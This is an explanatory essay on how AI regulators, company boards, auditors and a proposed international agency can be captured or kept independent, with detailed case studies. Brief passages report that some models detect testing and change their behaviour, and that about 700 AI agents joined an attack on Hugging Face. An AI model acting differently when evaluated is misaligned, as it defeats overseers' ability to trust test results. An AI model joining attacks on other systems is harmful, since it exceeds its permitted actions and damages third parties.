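The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three AI bodies but is not a separate legal entity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision in January 2024, as part of its technology department. In the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, any reference to the Office means the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which underlie products such as chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the fines at the EU's Court of Justice.

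A government like Fidesz's could not easily take over the Office. Each member state proposes one of the 27 commissioners, the European Parliament must approve them as a group, and commissioners may not take instructions from any government. Anyone seeking control of the Office would have to win over the Commission, which usually decides by majority.

The greater risk comes from the Commission's other tasks. The same commissioners who could fine an American developer also negotiate trade with the United States and want Europe's own AI companies to grow. They could transfer the Office's director, cut its staff or decline to open a case without amending the AI Act. EU law gives data protection authorities much stronger safeguards. Their members must act with complete independence, and a government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job.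 When Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, the Court of Justice ruled against it. The AI Act contains no comparable safeguards for the Office.

A scientific panel of independent experts is meant to partly compensate. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may investigate but doesn't have to, though the alert at least creates a record that officials would need to explain later. The panel would protect the public better if it could publish alerts without the Commission's consent and if someone other than the Commission chose its members.

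### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security, away from questions such as bias. Parliament did not vote on either step. The institute tests frontier models before and after release, but it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch.

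The National Audit Office shows how British law can protect a watchdog. Its head, the comptroller and auditor general, serves a single ten-year term. The prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Commons' Public Accounts Committee to propose a candidate, and removal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. An ordinary majority could repeal these rules, as it could any British statute, but it would have to do so openly.

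The institute's weakness also gives it some protection, because a minister has little reason to capture a body that can't stop anyone. If Parliament gave it power to block a model, control of its leadership would become worth fighting over, so Parliament should write rules on appointment and removal before granting that power.

### Proposals for a separate regulator

Several legislators have proposed something more independent, usually with more detail on what the regulator would do than on who could dismiss its head.

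In the US Senate, Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 followed the traditional American design, with five commissioners whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. That design depended on limits on dismissal, which would now probably fail after *Slaughter*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced models to submit to government testing before release. It puts the programme in the Department of Energy, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. The difference between the two bills matters less after *Slaughter*, though a commission would still have several members who vote and might disagree in public.

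In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond has twice introduced a bill in the House of Lords to create an AI Authority. It would require the minister to set up the body by regulations, and would let the minister change its functions or dissolve it the same way after consultation. The minister would therefore have most of the powers needed to control the body from the start. Private members' bills rarely become law, and their drafters may expect the details to come later. But Tunisia's election commission shows the risk of letting one person change a watchdog's membership by decree.

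### How rules that make compliance visible can teach evasion

A government can also misuse an oversight body without dismissing anyone, by learning what its procedures allow. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this risk mathematically for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, such as who gets a permit or which firm an inspector visits. The paper does not model regulators of AI companies, but its reasoning applies to any office that works through standard tests and recorded approvals.

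The model has three stages. First, legislators and agencies set safeguards, such as limits on access and a right of appeal. Then the government adopts AI under pressure to save money or time, and decides how widely to use it and how far to standardise the checks on its output. Finally, an election brings in a successor, who with some probability wants to weaken democratic checks.

Standardisation grows with scale because people cannot review everything. If an agency uses AI for ten thousand cases a year, it can send a tenth of them to a human reviewer. At ten million it can't, so it writes fixed criteria for which cases pass and which need attention. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what triggers a challenge the "alignment surface". A fixed line makes departures easier for honest overseers to spot, but it also helps an insider find harmful actions that pass.

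He calls this second kind of abuse "within-form" erosion, in which every step follows the procedure. An official drafts an action, checks whether the system flags it, changes the wording or the order of steps, and tries again. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt passes, does real damage and survives long enough to matter. If the official can make *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*MN*).

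In a hypothetical case where *q* is 1 percent, 20 attempts at each of ten decision points give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Cutting the attempts to five per point reduces that chance to 39 percent. Keeping 20 attempts but making courts fast enough to halve *q* reduces it only to 63 percent.

Standardisation also lowers the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, so Peterson combines the two effects. He writes the total risk under a hostile successor as *F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × e^(−*μ*), where *F*₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds and *μ* measures the danger of within-form abuse. In his simplest version, *μ* rises with the scale of AI use multiplied by the degree of standardisation, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1.

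Suppose, again using invented figures, that *F*₀ is 0.5 × (1 − *s*)² and *μ* is 0.5 × *s*. With no standardisation the risk is 50 percent. It falls to about 32 percent when *s* is 0.55, because records and rules make blatant abuse harder. It then rises to 39 percent at full standardisation, because little blatant abuse is left to prevent while the insider's search keeps getting easier.

The turning point depends on the assumptions that early rules do the most to deter open abuse and that clearer rules make searching easier. Peterson concedes that precise rules may also shrink the grey area in which an insider can search. If they shrink it fast enough, the risk never rises again. He has no data, so nobody knows which side of the turning point a real agency is on.

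In the model, a crisis can also do lasting damage. A budget emergency pushes a government to expand automated decisions quickly, while safeguards come later because they need statutes, staff and money. When the emergency passes, a well-meaning government may undo part of the expansion, stop when further repair no longer seems worthwhile, and leave the rest to its successor.

Reforms usually combine records that let outsiders trace and contest a decision with criteria that insiders can reuse from one case to the next. Peterson recommends separating the two, because in his model the records always reduce risk and the reusable criteria always increase it. He also recommends limiting how many variants one office can submit, keeping the people who test a proposal apart from those who carry it out, and giving courts or appeal bodies the means to reverse harmful decisions quickly.

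Hungary's State Audit Office used an existing rule on donations to penalise Jobbik. In AI regulation, a government could similarly learn from published model tests how to fail a disfavoured developer or pass a friendly one. Keeping the tests secret would make this harder for outsiders to learn, but insiders would still know it, so the better defence is to let someone outside the government rerun the tests.

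### The case for political control

Protecting a regulator from politicians can also make it less accountable to voters. An AI regulator with real powers could delay a product worth billions or let a dangerous one through, and voters would have a strong interest in replacing the officials responsible. In Roberts's account, they can do so only if an elected president answers for the regulator and can dismiss those officials.

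The history of *Humphrey's Executor* weakens the case for the precedent more than its defenders usually admit. William Humphrey, the commissioner Franklin Roosevelt dismissed, was a former Republican congressman who owed his post mainly to party loyalty, according to Gorsuch. He also had close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated. For-cause protection, meant for neutral experts, had shielded a partisan who was friendly to a regulated industry and opposed a newly elected government's programme. AI regulation faces the same problem, because much of the expertise is in the companies, and people move between them and government.

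Roberts adds that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, since Congress controls its budget and statute. He could quote Kagan, one of the dissenters, who had written as a professor in 2001 that freeing agencies from the president tends to give Congress more control over them. Fidesz's appointees in Hungary are the worst version of the problem, because their long terms keep them in office after the party's defeat.

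But for-cause protection still let a president dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job or broke the law, and Cook's case required only notice and a hearing first. At-will removal can also weaken the accountability that Roberts wants. Voters can blame a president for a bad decision only if they learn about it, and an official who fears dismissal has less reason to report it. Slaughter warned more bluntly that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

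Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used six questions from political theory to assess six ways of governing AI. He gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the top rating for accountability in its regulation of AI medical devices, although the president can dismiss the agency's head at will. He cited the FDA's public summaries of its decisions, expert advisory committees and power to recall products. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and they describe how the FDA is supposed to work, not how it would fare under a government determined to misuse it.

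Rost also identifies a problem that no appointment rule can solve. Some recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even a perfectly independent inspector might reach the wrong conclusion. An independent inspector is of little use without the skill and access to see what a model does. Britain's institute depends on developers' goodwill for that access. Where no public body can compel access, the remaining checks are the company's own board and any auditors it hires.

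The argument over removal becomes easier if one separates two kinds of decisions an AI regulator makes. How much risk a society should accept from a new model, and how much economic benefit it should give up to reduce that risk, are political questions for elected officials. Whether a particular model helped a tester design a pathogen is a question of fact, and a minister who dislikes the answer should not be able to dismiss the person who found it. The same distinction separates the advisory and prosecuting roles of Israel's attorney general.

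Under that division, ministers or a president would set the limits, and a protected body would run the tests and publish the results. Britain's Parliament and the EU could legislate for this, and American law still seems to allow it if the testing body works for Congress and has no power to give orders. Ministers could still underfund the body or set limits so loose that every model passes. But voters could judge loose limits against the published test results, whereas the 2025 changes to the American and British institutes left no such results to judge them by.

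## AI oversight by company boards, paid auditors and a proposed international agency

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has its own bodies for checking its leaders. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, a safety committee may be able to halt a release, and an outside auditor can report what went wrong. These bodies can fail without interference from a president or parliament, because they check the company's own managers. In a company, the five control points are who appoints the overseers, who can remove them, who can rewrite the company's charter, who controls money and information, and whether staff and investors accept the overseers' decisions.

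### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Directors elected one another. Three left during 2023 and were not replaced, so four votes were enough to remove any of the six who remained: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

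- **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and took the chair from Brockman, who resigned that evening. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.
- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with safety practices.
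- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman came to the office for talks, which failed. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.
- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
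- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal failed because almost all the employees threatened to quit. Constitutional judges in El Salvador also issued a ruling that nobody carried out, but there the police enforced the other side's will, whereas OpenAI's employees only threatened to leave, as any employee may. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

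The takeover was incomplete. Altman did not choose the new board alone, and the outgoing directors secured agreement that he and Brockman would stay off it at first and that an outside investigation would examine what had happened. The directors had also weakened their own case. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. If they had said so on the Friday they fired him, employees could have weighed it against their loyalty to him.

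The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusions that trust had broken down, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board the same day. The conclusions may be fair, but OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who hired the firm held their seats because the old board's attempt to remove Altman had failed.

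### The safety committee after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.

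The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained these terms in return for not opposing the restructuring. They can object if the company disregards the terms, which gives the committee support that the 2023 directors lacked. The committee's weakness is how its members are appointed. When the restructuring took effect, almost every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people who ran the business could also choose the members of the committee that might interrupt it.

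### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its first public share sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
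| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, including the other directors, with 50.1 percent of the votes |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | General shareholder matters, with the remaining votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

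The co-founders' special share carries no economic rights, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough to decide, four people control more than half the votes on general matters.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that the trustees would choose their own successors. This makes it hard for management to pack the trust, because executives do not appoint trustees. It also leaves outsiders with no ordinary way to replace trustees who perform badly.

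NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it, those directors would have to vote for it, and the staff would have to accept the result. OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss their chief executive, but the staff did not accept the decision.

The trust's main weakness is that others can change its powers or overrule it. Anthropic's 2023 plan let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Such an override has a sensible purpose, because a body that picks its own members might go badly wrong. But it also gives the company's leaders and staff, the same two groups that defeated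 OpenAI's board, a formal way to defeat the trustees. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, so it would be weakest while the people it was created to check are in charge.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most co-founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. If the trust's share had also lapsed, an investor with a majority of the votes would need two annual elections to replace two of the three groups. Anthropic also uses a stock exchange exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, which lets Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, sit on the committee that nominates directors.

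These rules protect Anthropic's leaders from investors much better than they protect the trustees from Anthropic's leaders. Protection from investors has some value for safety, because public shareholders could otherwise push a company to release a model early. It became relevant on 18 November, when Anthropic priced its shares, as Day notes in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (2026), a polemic against companies that keep their models closed.

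Governments can also put pressure on a board. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, while its board was reportedly preparing to remove him. He had admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump personally lobbied the directors. The dispute was not about AI safety, and the directors may have had business reasons to want him back. But Trump had no formal say in who runs Nvidia, and rules on appointing directors would not have stopped him from lobbying them.

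### Who hires the auditor

Financial auditing is both a model and a warning for AI auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The audited company still pays its auditor.

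Laws and pledges on AI audits have so far copied only parts of this. Illinois's SB 315 is one of a wave of state laws on frontier AI, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles it out for requiring safety audits. Under this kind of requirement, the developer normally chooses and pays the audit firm, and can hire a different one next time. The developer can't avoid an audit by dismissing an auditor it dislikes, but it can look for a more agreeable one.

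New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. The two bills on the subject initially took different approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct.

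*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private certifiers on the grounds that a central regulator would be a legal chokepoint, open to capture through lobbying by AI companies and by everyone who wants to slow them down. A profession could lobby, for example, for a rule that one of its licensed members must review AI work that competes with its own. Having several private bodies would leave lobbyists without a single target. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of risky securities paid for their ratings.

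State approval removes incompetent or dishonest auditors but doesn't settle who chooses among the rest. If ten firms qualify and eight of them would report a particular fault, a developer that knows the firms well can hire one of the other two. If the state assigned the firm at random, the chance of a report would be 80 percent. Developers could still pay for the audits through a common fund.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company while it trains and tests its models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as committing the company only to this step and leaving any slowing of development to the industry as a whole. Embedded evaluators could see training records as well as the finished model, which would help when a model can detect that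 it is being tested.

AI developers can withdraw access from the outside evaluators they invite. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, declines payment from developers for its evaluations, so they can't threaten to withhold fees, but they can deny it access. Invited evaluators can still publish uncomfortable findings, as METR did in August 2026 when it reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Without a contract or law guaranteeing access, however, METR can't know whether its next request will be granted.

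The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose business now belongs to SpaceX. The accord consists of four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of its wording:

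1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet to set the standards themselves. The pact has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month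 and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they don't help identify one that hires an undemanding auditor.

The board committee is meant to protect the auditor from management, as in financial auditing. That protection depends on how secure the directors' own positions are. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director, including the members of a formally independent committee.

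| Auditor or evaluator | Who picks | Who pays | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit required by law, as in Illinois | Normally the developer | The developer | The developer, which must then hire another |
| Auditor validated by the state, as in California | Normally the developer, from those the state accepts | The developer | The developer, or the state by withdrawing its acceptance |
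| Embedded evaluator | The developer, by invitation | Depends on the evaluator; METR declines fees | The developer, by ending access |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer, with no legal penalty |

Developers have reason to prefer this arrangement to a regulator. In an October 2026 letter to California's governor, OpenAI backed annual independent audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its support may be sincere, but a stricter test would be whether OpenAI also accepts an auditor that someone else chooses.

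### Influence without a takeover

Companies also try to shape the public bodies that regulate them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms for doing so in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. The list came from earlier work on industries such as tobacco and oil and from ten months of the team's weekly meetings.

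Two team members then independently labelled each of 100 news articles. The team drew 25 at random from an initial batch it had collected itself. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose these, the team narrowed 24,629 search results to 683 by title keywords, then to 181 by hand, and sampled from those.

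They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Influence over research and public debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them conveniently. About half the articles contained an argument used to justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The total of 249 is a count of labels in selected articles, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any regulation. The results depended heavily on which articles were selected, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the articles the team had collected and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The title filter also favoured stories about companies, because its words included "openai", "nvidia" and "musk". The two readers at first chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, had some in common for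 44 and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. The list of mechanisms also includes exaggerating what a product can do, which is objectionable but doesn't by itself give a company power over a regulator.

The study is more useful as a catalogue, because it shows that industry influence looks little like court-packing. Packing a court takes a vote or a decree, and the date and the new judges' names are public. Regulatory capture usually leaves the same officials in place, so it has no such date. The economist George Stigler thought capture was the normal outcome, writing that "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the tendency towards capture is stronger where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and companies know much more than their regulators.

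Staggered terms and supermajorities do little against this kind of pressure, because an official with a long, secure term can still be persuaded and may want a job afterwards. Public records of meetings, waiting periods before officials join a company, and government experts who can run their own tests address it more directly. Industry influence and government control can also combine. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them officials kept a stake in a company while in office.

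### Where companies differ from states

Voters eventually removed the governments that had packed the courts in Poland and Hungary, but AI companies don't hold general elections. Anthropic's founders can outvote its public investors, and the OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders. A governing party may respect a court because it fears being in opposition one day, and that incentive is much weaker for a founder who expects to stay.

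András Baka and Xero Flor could take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, but Toner and McCauley had no foreign court to turn to. However, unlike a government, a company does not command the police or write the law, and a state can force it to hand over documents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing practices, a suit the company called unfair. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers, though since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove its commissioners at will.

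Employees can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country, and they take much of its value with them. Employees' threat to leave OpenAI defeated its overseers, whereas reservists and unions in Israel used a similar threat to stop the first judicial selection bill. Employees are a powerful but unreliable protection because which side they take depends on what they know, whom they trust and what they stand to lose. Overseers who expect a dispute should give staff their reasons early and protect employees who report problems, so that staff hear more than management's account.

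### An international agency

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a foreign overseer in May 2023, six months before the board crisis. They wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. They did not set out rules for appointing its head, funding it or withdrawing from it, but a copy of the IAEA would inherit that agency's rules on these points.

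The IAEA's 35-member board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all members elects the rest. The board appoints the director general for four years, with the conference's approval. An AI agency on this model would reserve seats for the United States and China, whose developers would be the main ones it inspects. Requiring both countries to agree on a chief inspector would keep out loyalists of either one but risk deadlock, so the agency would need another way to appoint one that neither country controls.

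The heads of international bodies can be forced out too. In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its first director general, José Bustani, at the request of the United States. The vote was 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, and he said that it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. In 2003 a tribunal for employment disputes in international organisations ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but, like Baka, he had already lost the job. An AI agency could let such a tribunal suspend a dismissal until it has ruled.

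Members pay the IAEA's regular budget in assessed shares, and the United States owes about a quarter of it. A state with that large a share can leave an agency short of money by paying late. An AI agency could spread the risk by having national governments collect a fee from developers based on the computing power they use. Those governments could still withhold the money, but it would belong to the agency.

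Withdrawal is the hardest problem for an international agency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most states to accept IAEA inspections, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, a government could give notice, wait three months and lawfully resume a training run that the agency had stopped.

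*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, for how well they regulate AI. Members would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries. A state that withdrew from the organisation would lose its certificate, and with it many of its customers. That threat would restrain most countries, but it would be weakest against the United States and China, whose markets the other members depend on most.
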